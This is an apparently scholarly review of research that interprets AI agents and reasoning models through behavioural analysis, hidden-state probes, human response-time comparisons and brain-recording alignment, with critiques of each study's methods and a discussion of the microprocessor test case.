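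Even finding the step that went wrong is difficult when the damage appears only later. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an approach in which a language model reads the finished transcript and a probe scores the hidden state at the last token of each step to identify the one that caused the failure. Each transcript in the training data has exactly one such step, so the approach fits failures with a single clear error, such as a missing bracket, better than runs that gradually drifted off course.

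*Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, proposes a framework for analysing more than the model, called ATLIS (Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack). Its five layers cover the agent's visible actions, the model's internals, the link between those internals and the agent's reasoning, coordination between agents, and safety checks. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and the intensive analysis of internals starts only after an incident.

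One illustration of ATLIS is a hospital system whose referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Monitoring flags the change, the deeper layers trace it to how the system weights its memories and hands over work, and a clinician steps in. This is a plausible account of where such a fault could lie, but only an experiment with known faults could show whether ATLIS finds causes that an ordinary log of actions would miss.

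### An agent studied like a foraging animal

Neuroscientists already have methods for studying long sequences of behaviour, because animals, like agents, don't live in separate trials. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to agents in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agents use no language and learned by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely.

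An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep, and avoid predators. Cows run out where it has been eating, so it has to move on and come back later. At every step it receives

reward = 0.1 × [1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy)]

where s is +1 if the quantity is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four above half gets 0.5, and a hungry but otherwise healthy one gets 0.3.

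In a new arena, trained agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, as ants and bees do, and later returned to known food patches by direct routes. Mice make a similar shift in unfamiliar mazes. The researchers used a generalized linear model to analyse how agents chose between patches. This model, a standard tool for studying animals' choices, estimates how much each feature of an option affects the decision. The agents preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often.

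The agents' behaviour also changed during training in ways that the reward curve only partly showed. For about the first 20,000 rounds, they stayed near their starting point and waited. Then they abruptly began to travel further, make more tools and balance food against water.

The researchers then studied the agent's memory, a recurrent network of 512 artificial neurons. They trained a linear decoder to predict, from the network's activity at one step, how far and in which direction the agent would move over a given number of later steps. They did the same for earlier positions. Both worked better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps away. For comparison, the agents ate about once every 95 steps.

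Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as memory and planning that emerged without any built-in model of the world. The evidence for memory is good, since agents without a recurrent network did much worse, but the evidence for planning is weaker. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena will probably be further west 100 steps later, whatever its plan, so a decoder given only its present position can predict some of its future movement. A stricter test would compare agents that were at the same place but later went to different patches.

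The position code emerged only when the researchers also trained the agents to report their own position. Without this additional objective, decoding accuracy fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

### Memory in a state or in a text

A ForageWorld agent carries only the activity of its 512 neurons from one step to the next, so whatever it remembers must be in that activity, as in a brain. A program could delete all of a language-model agent's hidden states after every turn, and the model would recompute them from the text at the start of the next one.

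An experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) shows how much an agent's actions can depend on its own record of earlier steps. An agent built on Qwen3-235B received an order for a step it had already completed. The experiment kept the earlier history fixed and changed only the agent's record of having booked the step. When the record was rewritten as ordinary prose, the agent booked the step again in 36% of its replies. When the record was erased, it did so in 79%. Even with the record intact and an accurate checklist in the request, it repeated the step in 10% of replies. The agent apparently relied more on its own record than on the checklist.

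Erasing that line is in effect a lesion of a single memory. The difference between the two kinds of agent affects several other methods as well:

| Method | Recurrent agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path analysis and models of choice | Use the record of movements and choices | Use the log of actions |
| Decoding memories from the present state | Covers everything the agent carries forward | Can miss what the model will look up in the text or a file |
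| Linear or switching models of how the state changes | Their main assumption holds if they use the full state and the input | One hidden state per turn leaves out most of the history |
| Lesions | Remove neurons or disturb the carried state | Remove components, or erase or rewrite part of the text |
| Replaying a run | Restore the state and the environment | Restore the text, the files and the environment |

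The behavioural methods carry over best because they don't depend on how an agent stores its past. This supports the argument for studying behaviour before looking for its mechanism. The dynamical methods suit ForageWorld agents much better than agents built on language models, which are most of the agents people now use.

### Decoded maps in a grid world

When an agent makes a wrong move, it may not be pursuing its goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these two explanations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid printed as text, with one token per square, and asked it to reach a goal by moving one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open fields to mazes.

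The researchers recorded the model's hidden states just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small neural network to predict from these states and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The network was right for about 70% of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

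This gave them a decoded map for each step, from which they could calculate the best moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% on the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

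That conclusion needs a baseline, because a wrong move can look right on a faulty map by chance. If the goal lies above and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are equally good. Shifting the agent or the goal by a square or two may make a different pair correct. The researchers could have provided this baseline by scoring the same moves on maps with random errors of similar size.

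The true grid also explained the agent's behaviour better overall. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. If the agent were acting on the decoded maps, the second figure should be higher. Arghal and colleagues reply that picking a single position for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

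Some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the model. The whole grid was in the prompt, so the model could look up the real positions through attention when it chose a move. The interventions also suggest this. Replacing hidden states in a single layer, at the kind of tokens the probe had read, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in all layers did, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the model wrote its move.

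The researchers also decoded the model's next move, with 41.5% accuracy before reasoning and 66.5% after. Over the same period, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. But after reasoning, the model is about to write that action, so the decoder may be detecting the next word, as Han and colleagues found in chains of thought.

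Before the agent reasoned, the decoder correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1%, but routes often continue in one direction, so simply guessing "right" five times might do considerably better.

Behavioural tests revealed a cause of wrong moves that the maps could not show. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting.

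### Following a belief round by round

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models had to gather the evidence themselves, unlike in a grid world, where the agent sees everything at once. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. On each round, some buttons may be unavailable. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button.

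The calculation behind a perfect player's belief is simple. At the start, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If button C shows red, its probability becomes

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

If it shows green instead, the probability drops to 0.0625. A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, similar to the best language models.

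People and models lost games for different reasons. Compared with the perfect player, people lost 1.5 percentage points from pressing uninformative buttons and 5.8 from drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Models that reasoned at length lost 5.1 points from choosing uninformative buttons and 2.9 from drawing wrong conclusions.

To describe these differences, the researchers fitted a model of behaviour with a few adjustable parameters. One of them, β, controls memory. If β is positive, evidence n rounds old has a weight of e^(−βn). With β = 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago counts for 37% as much as new evidence. At β = 0 all evidence counts equally, and with a negative β early evidence dominates. Other parameters describe how strongly beliefs determine choices, any preference for particular buttons, and the tendency to repeat the last press. The fitted model predicted new choices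 better than a simple count of each player's habits, for people and for every language model.

The researchers then recorded gpt-oss-20b in 50 games at high reasoning effort and 50 at low effort. They averaged the hidden states of the last five reasoning tokens in each round. Linear probes decoded the chosen button from these averages with an R² above 0.8. In one game, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. At high effort, the hidden states left the region typical of C in round 12, passed through the region for B, and stayed near the region for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the region for C throughout. The fitted model had predicted both patterns.

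This is an attractive way to connect behaviour with internal activity, since researchers can use the fitted model to decide in advance what to look for. But the round-by-round result comes from a single game, and Guiomar and colleagues describe it as correlational. They had also defined the regions by the button the model chose. Hidden states that merely contained the upcoming choice would also follow the fitted model, which describes those choices.

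This explanation is more likely because the researchers traced the path in layer 1 of 24, near where the probes worked best. Hidden states in that layer mostly reflect the current token, and the last words of the reasoning may well name the button. To separate the model's belief from its next choice, they could use rounds in which the favoured button is unavailable. The model would then have to press another button, but a real trace of its belief should still point to the favoured one.

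### Changes of direction between turns

In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations and tried to use hidden states to improve the agent. Some of their data came from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must look up records, follow company rules and make changes. In each turn, they recorded one hidden state at the last token of the customer's message, before the agent acted.

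Their main measure compares the latest movement of the hidden state with the one before:

κ = cosine of the angle between (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) and (hₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₂)

If three successive states lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the movements are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and κ is −0.71, which means the path has partly turned back on itself. Negative values are not unusual, since unrelated points give about −0.5. On average, κ was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed runs than in successful ones across all six combinations of model and task.

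The researchers also measured how quickly the states spread out over a run. The states spread out more in successful runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the airline tasks for either model.

They then let these measures decide when two Qwen3 models should write a long chain of thought before acting. *Geometry of Divergence* reports that success on τ-bench rose from 24.1% to 39.6% while the number of tokens fell by 11.2%. The starting point of 24.1% is an agent that never thinks at length. Averaging the published results over both models and both kinds of customer service gives a fuller picture:

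| When the agent thinks at length | Success | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104.8 |
| In the first two turns | 34.9% | 99.5 |
| In every turn | 35.3% | 104.1 |
| In the first two turns, then when the states spread out quickly | 38.1% | 94.8 |
| In the first two turns, then when the path turns back | 39.4% | 91.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from thinking in the first two turns, before κ is available. The geometric trigger adds about 4.5 points. The published 39.6% matches the average from taking the better of the two geometric triggers in each setting. The threshold for κ also differed between settings, and the gain may shrink if researchers have to set the threshold before seeing the results.

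The trigger based on spread worked nearly as well as the other trigger, which is puzzling because it made the agent think when the states spread out quickly, a sign of success according to the earlier analysis. Perhaps the agent benefits from thinking in some of the later turns, and it matters less which ones. A trigger that fired at random equally often would test this. Another comparison already provides some evidence for it. With the smaller model in the shop tasks, thinking whenever the agent was about to look something up gave 39.3% success, compared with 39.7% for κ.

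### Failing runs or difficult tasks

A measure that separates failed runs from successful ones may only reflect task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how large this effect can be. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor based only on these success rates assigns a low risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and a high risk to every attempt at the second.

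The AUC compares each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes. In 81 of these 100 pairs, a failure on the hard task is paired with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task, so the predictor ties them, and each tie counts as half. It ranks the last pair wrongly. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor uses no data from the runs. Within either task it is 0.50, no better than chance.

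In the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of such pairs were of runs from different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on hidden states were also weak early in the run. Prediction improved later in the run and worked better for weaker agents.

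This may explain why other results seem to conflict. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes predicted eventual failure with an AUC of 0.86 after a single round of a crafting game. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of a model's uncertainty barely predicted failure in long research tasks until 80 to 90% of the run was over. The studies differ in models, tasks and signals, but a high AUC after one round could largely reflect the task the agent was given, since it has hardly done anything yet. Liang and colleagues also compared runs across many customer requests, so differences between the requests may also explain part of their difference in κ.

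Predicting that a task is hard helps in deciding how much computing to give it, but stopping a run early requires knowing that this particular attempt is failing. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the predictor reached an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within the same task, far above what early predictors achieved.

The same problem affects one of the most realistic studies of an agent's hidden states, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers recorded 22,714 runs in which two models repaired software from real projects. They ran the project's tests after every edit and trained probes to tell whether the current code would pass. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers. Probes could also predict better than chance whether the code would pass up to about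 25 steps later, a range the researchers call the agent's programming horizon.

They kept all runs of a task together when they divided the data, so a probe couldn't memorise the test tasks, but it could still learn what difficult tasks have in common. Predicting the code's quality 25 steps ahead may also require no foresight. Half the runs had 52 steps or more, but the typical run contained only two edits, so the code was often the same 25 steps later. Restricting the test to cases where an edit changed the result would distinguish foresight from judging the current code.

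Silva and colleagues used real software, and Aghzal and colleagues used live websites, but both took their tasks from benchmarks. The other experiments used games, simulated customers or small artificial networks. Most of the language models whose hidden states the researchers recorded had at most about 35 billion parameters. Comparing successes and failures on the same task is also harder with an agent that works for real users, because people rarely make the same request ten times. A company could save the text, files and tool results at the start of a request and run the agent repeatedly in a copy of that environment.

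## Comparing a model's effort with human response times and brain activity

Long before anyone could record brain activity in detail, psychologists inferred the stages of a mental process from how long people took to respond, an approach known as mental chronometry. Since 2025, researchers have applied this idea to reasoning models by counting the tokens a model writes before it answers. Others have compared models' hidden states directly with brain recordings of people doing the same task. Both kinds of study have found similarities between people and models, but it is much harder to tell whether the two reach their answers in a similar way.

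### Donders' subtraction

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed a way to measure a stage of thought that nobody can observe directly. The researcher times two tasks that differ only in that stage and subtracts one time from the other. Here is an example with invented times:

| Task | Stages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key when a light comes on | Notice, press | 200 ms |
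| Press if the light is red, do nothing if it is green | Notice, identify the colour, press | 240 ms |
| Press the left key for red, the right key for green | Notice, identify the colour, choose a key, press | 290 ms |

Identifying the colour takes 240 − 200 = 40 ms, and choosing a key takes 290 − 240 = 50 ms.

The method assumes that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged, which often isn't true. In the second task, a person can get one finger ready before the light appears. In the third, either hand might have to move, so the press itself may take longer. If the press takes 20 ms longer, choosing a key takes only 30 ms, but the times in the table would be the same either way.

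In 1969, the psychologist Saul Sternberg suggested keeping all the stages of a task and making two of them harder, first separately and then together. Suppose a dimmer light adds 30 ms and an awkward arrangement of keys adds 60 ms. If the two changes affect separate, successive stages, together they should add 90 ms. A very different total would suggest that they affect the same stage.

Additivity is also in doubt for reasoning models. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an attempt to train models on examples with additive thinking times. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training cut reasoning effort's deviation from additivity by 40.5%, so the model's effort was far from additive beforehand. Subtracting token counts is therefore no safer than subtracting response times.

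### Tokens in place of milliseconds

This line of work started with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025 by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT. They gave people and models seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

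DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within a task and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Five other open models showed similar results. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding.

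The 0.57 correlation is more informative than the 0.97 because it compares problems of the same kind. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, one for each task, and the tasks differ so much that most measures of effort would put them in roughly the same order. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² = 0.32).

Long problems also take longer to read, which could create a correlation between model effort and human response times even if the reasoning isn't similar. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, September 2026) controlled for this. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in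 front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance.

Arthur chose this story task because the difficulty of a syllogism is partly visible in its form, so a model could learn to write more about hard-looking forms without searching any harder for the answer. The stories lack this cue. The study used 160 stories, and each of 120 people answered 40 of them.

Item length correlated with response time at 0.67, so controlling for it mattered. With length held constant, the correlation between token count and response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that was asked to think step by step, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There is thus only weak evidence that training a model to reason makes its effort more human-like.

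Letting a model choose its words more randomly and averaging many runs improved the match. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur suggests that the model benefits from exploring several lines of reasoning. But averaging also reduces random variation in length, just as averaging over about 30 people does for each human time, so the correlation could have risen even if every run explored the problem in the same way.

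People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur treats the shared errors as evidence of reasoning rather than memorised answers. They could also mean that some official answers are debatable. The dataset's creators deliberately kept pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart, and people did no better than chance on the items R1 missed.

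Models' token counts don't match human response times on every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on made-up words. One model, o4-mini, tended to use more tokens when people took longer to respond, but the results did not support a general correspondence between the two measures.

### What determines the length of a chain of thought

A person normally responds soon after reaching a decision. The length of a model's chain of thought also depends on how developers trained it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared models with different training on six of the MIT tasks, leaving out ARC:

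| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by rewarding correct answers | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models, asked to think step by step | 0.53 |
| Six models trained to imitate R1's written reasoning | 0.34 |

The imitators often answered correctly and wrote reasoning that looked like R1's, but the length of their reasoning was a poorer predictor of how hard people found the problems. Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort emerges from reward-based training and is lost when other models imitate the reasoning. The claim about imitation is well supported, but the claim about reward-based training is less convincing because the ordinary models came close to R1 without being trained as reasoning models.

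They also propose that the imitators simply multiply the length of the ordinary models' output by a constant of about 2.44. That can't explain the lower correlation, because they calculated it from logarithms. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. Imitation must also have changed which problems received long answers.

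Some models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort. Ivan Vankov and colleagues, who criticised the MIT study, found that this setting barely affected accuracy in five of six tasks and that the model wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2. They suspected that token counts reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang tested the low, medium and high settings in two GPT-OSS models and found that the match with human response times was almost the same at each, which they see as a sign that it is stable. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens, especially in arithmetic, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a model thought for much longer or shorter.

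Their arithmetic results are a better reply to Vankov and colleagues. They applied Donders' method to tokens by comparing sums with and without a carry. People took reliably longer when a sum in digits needed a carry, but the effect was smaller and unreliable when the sum was in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carries in digits. General wordiness wouldn't produce this. The evidence is still modest, since a reliable effect in one format and an unreliable one in the other doesn't establish that the formats differ. A carry also takes extra words to write down, whatever the computation behind it.

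The length of a model's reasoning text also depends on how familiar the problem is. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small transformers to write out the steps of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze, so they knew exactly how many steps each maze required. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the text was only loosely related to the number of steps. In the few cases where length did follow the number of steps, the mazes were closer to the training mazes, which suggests that the models were approximately recalling their training data. Because people are also slower on unfamiliar problems, familiarity alone could make token counts and response times rise together.

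A long chain can also mean that a particular attempt is going badly. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed more thinking, but that when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its shorter chains were more often correct. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. Correlations across problems hide differences between attempts at the same problem, so researchers should compare those attempts directly, as with agents' failed runs.

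*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort from hidden states instead. At each token, the method compares predictions read from intermediate layers with the final prediction. In GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Qwen models, this measure reflected accuracy more reliably than token count did. It might also be a better counterpart to human response time, but comparisons with people still usually use token counts.

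### Comparing hidden states with EEG

Two systems can take equally long on a problem but represent it differently, so some researchers compare the representations directly. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 25 people as they completed rows of icons. Each row followed one of eight abstract patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, with different icons standing for the letters. The researchers gave eight language models the icons' names as text.

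Electrodes have no natural counterparts among artificial neurons, so the researchers compared how the brain and the model distinguish between patterns. For each of the 28 pairs that eight patterns form, they measured how much people's brain responses differed and how much a model's hidden states differed, then correlated the two lists of numbers. A high correlation means that patterns the model represents similarly also tend to produce similar brain responses.

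The researchers used an eye tracker to find when a person's gaze landed on each icon, then averaged the brain activity that followed. At the frontal electrodes, this activity's correlation with the models averaged 0.61, and a correlation this high would occur by chance about once in 100 tries. The correlation was 0.16 for activity aligned with the person's response and 0.02 for activity at rest before the trial. They had focused their main hypothesis on the frontal electrodes and chose each model's layer without using the EEG, so they didn't pick the best of many comparisons.

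But the hidden states came from the words of the sequence itself, not from any reasoning the model wrote about it. The match was also strongest while people were looking at the icons. ABCDDCBA contains four different icons and ABCDEEDC contains five, so a system that registered only repetition would represent some patterns as more alike than others. A person and a model could share this sensitivity to repetition without using the same method to complete the row. Pinier and colleagues say that their results don't establish a shared reasoning mechanism.

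More accurate models did not always behave more like people. Llama-3.3-70B was among the most accurate, but its pattern of easy and hard problems matched the human pattern less well (0.42) than Phi-4's did (0.78), even though Phi-4 got only 32% right.

### Video games in the scanner

Two groups used fMRI recordings of 32 people learning simple video games whose rules they had to discover. Each person played six games, with nine one-minute levels per game. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models the games as text, replacing informative names such as "key" with colours. They compared the models with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with EMPA, a program that infers the rules explicitly.

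The reasoning models took a much more human-like number of steps before a first win. On a measure where 0 means the same distribution as people's, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and the two reinforcement-learning agents more than 3. The similarity was weaker after the first win, when people typically needed 32 steps to win the level again and the models needed 45 to 88. Some smaller models replayed their first winning route even when they had described a shorter one in their written reasoning.

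To compare the models with the brain, the researchers used the models' hidden states to predict the fMRI signal. The reasoning models predicted it about ten times as well as the reinforcement-learning agents, and more than six times as well as untrained networks of the same design. The comparison with untrained networks matters most because it shows that the match doesn't come merely from feeding a description of the game into a large network.

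Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the model represents the state of the game rather than its planning or reasoning. For the brain comparison, they used a format that switched off the model's written reasoning, so the result concerns reasoning models but not their chains of thought.

Lynn (2026), in *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, reports correlations of about 0.06 for the reasoning models and below 0.01 for the reinforcement-learning agents. Lynn also reports that the match survived when the researchers shuffled the order of the hidden states within a level, which separates each state from the moment it belongs to. If Lynn's description is accurate, much of the match must come from things that stay the same throughout a level, such as its layout or the type of game.

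In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings but showed the models images of the game. One type of model, given no instructions, reached an average correlation of 0.029, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for a reinforcement-learning agent. That agent was a weak comparison because its predictions used only statistics of its actions, not its internal activity.

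A correlation of 0.029 accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the signal. fMRI is noisy, and this average includes parts of the cortex that may have had little to do with the game. The 0.029 can't be compared directly with the 0.61 from the EEG study, which averaged over many trials and people before calculating correlations.

Oota and colleagues also tested written reasoning in Qwen3.5. Hidden states from its chain of thought tended to predict brain activity less well than those from its final choice of action. This is a trend in one model, and the method may have put the reasoning at a disadvantage. The researchers represented each chain by its last token or by the average of all its tokens, which discards the order of the steps. The model could also write a full analysis of images covering less than two seconds of play, while the player had to keep moving. The weaker match might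 mean that the model reasons differently from the player, or only that there is no sensible way to align a written analysis with a few seconds of brain activity.

### From similarity to a shared process

Almost any solver takes longer on harder problems, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a model reasons as people do. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that the length of models' reasoning grew in proportion to the size of logic problems, and people would presumably also need longer for larger ones. Marin Dujmović, another critic of the MIT study, pointed out that a bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way.

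The usual statistics make this problem worse. Suppose one solver needs n steps for a problem of size n and another needs n²:

| Size of problem | Steps, first solver | Steps, second solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 |

These algorithms are very different, but the correlation between the two columns of steps is exactly 1 after the logarithmic transformation that most of these studies use, because log n² = 2 log n. Researchers would notice the difference only if they also compared how steeply effort rises with size.

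De Varda and colleagues reply that they are claiming a similarity at the rational level, not the algorithmic one, meaning that people and models both spend more effort where a problem demands it, whatever method they use. Their data support that claim fairly well. But it is much weaker than the claim that people and models think alike, and it gives researchers little help in predicting what a model will do inside a chain of thought.

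*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a stronger claim would require. People and models must do equivalent tasks. Researchers must state their linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects a measurement of the model with one of the person, such as "more tokens correspond to more time". They must then check the match on the comparisons that distinguish rival theories, because a model can fit well overall and still fail on those. Finally, they must compare several models, or altered versions of one model, to find out what the match depends on.

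Most of the studies do well on the first two requirements, and several meet the last, which the untrained networks in the fMRI study and the imitators of R1 help to address. Fewer comparisons separate rival theories. The carry experiment comes closest, and Sternberg's approach suggests how to extend it. Researchers could add a carry, add a third number, and then do both. If people slow down by more than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because they have to hold more in memory, while a model only writes one extra line for each change, people and the model are probably doing the arithmetic differently, even though both take longer on harder problems. Overall results can hide such differences. In the button game described earlier, people and the best models won about equally often but made different kinds of mistakes.

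The linking hypothesis also needs work. As Shah and colleagues point out, a chain of thought can leave out what drove the answer or justify an answer that was already determined. In a timed experiment, a person's response time ends when they press the key, so the number of tokens before the model commits to an answer would be a closer match than the length of the whole chain.

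## Running the methods where the right answer is known

Many of the disputes so far, such as whether a probe has found a decision or only the next word, are hard to settle because nobody knows in advance what the model is doing. Researchers can instead test a method on a system they already understand completely and see whether it gives the right account. They can also test it on something with nothing to find, such as a dead animal or an untrained network. If the method produces a finding there too, similar findings elsewhere prove little.

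### The processor behind Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early Apple computers and Atari games. The simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors (switches) at every moment. The "behaviours" studied were the first seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

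Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make an adder, and so on up to the whole chip. A good method should have led towards this description.

| Method | What it reported | How the chip works |
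|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different circuits. |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | No transistor belongs to a game. Each helps with a simple operation such as adding. |
| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for some brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness. |
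| Average the switching within each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves and differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, but no effect of the accumulator (the register for results) on the other registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the other registers. |
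| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes. |

The lesion results are the easiest to misread. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any one of another 200 stopped two of them. A further 186 each stopped only one game, presumably because that game happened to use an operation during start-up that the other two didn't. These could be mistaken for "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Pitfall transistors".

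Most of these readings were accurate, and the data were complete and noise-free, so better recordings wouldn't have helped. Researchers who study language models also have complete, noise-free data. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known to look for an adder. That supports starting with a hypothesis about the algorithm.

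Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and learning constantly changes their wiring, whereas a chip's hardware stays the same whatever program it runs. Anthony Zador, cited earlier for his call for more research joining neuroscience and AI, largely agreed with the paper. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain isn't a processor, but see little reason to assume that the methods would work better on a brain.

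*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, gives one such reason. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on other levels can ignore its internals, so relating single transistors to the picture on the screen is close to hopeless. Learning, by contrast, adjusts a whole brain or neural network a little at a time, which may leave its parts more closely tied to things in the world. The essay notes that researchers have found units in language models that they can interpret and use to steer the output.

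That is a good argument against treating the chip results as conclusive for brains or language models. But it partly depends on the methods in question having worked, since a unit that seems interpretable might be another Donkey Kong transistor. A model's prompt also works a little like a program. With the same weights, a model can repair a web shop or play chess depending on the prompt, so a component that seems specific to one task may do something more general.

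Lindsay prefers trained networks to chips as a test bed because the networks have more in common with brains and because nobody knows beforehand how they work. People who already know how a system works may credit a method with an answer they supplied themselves.

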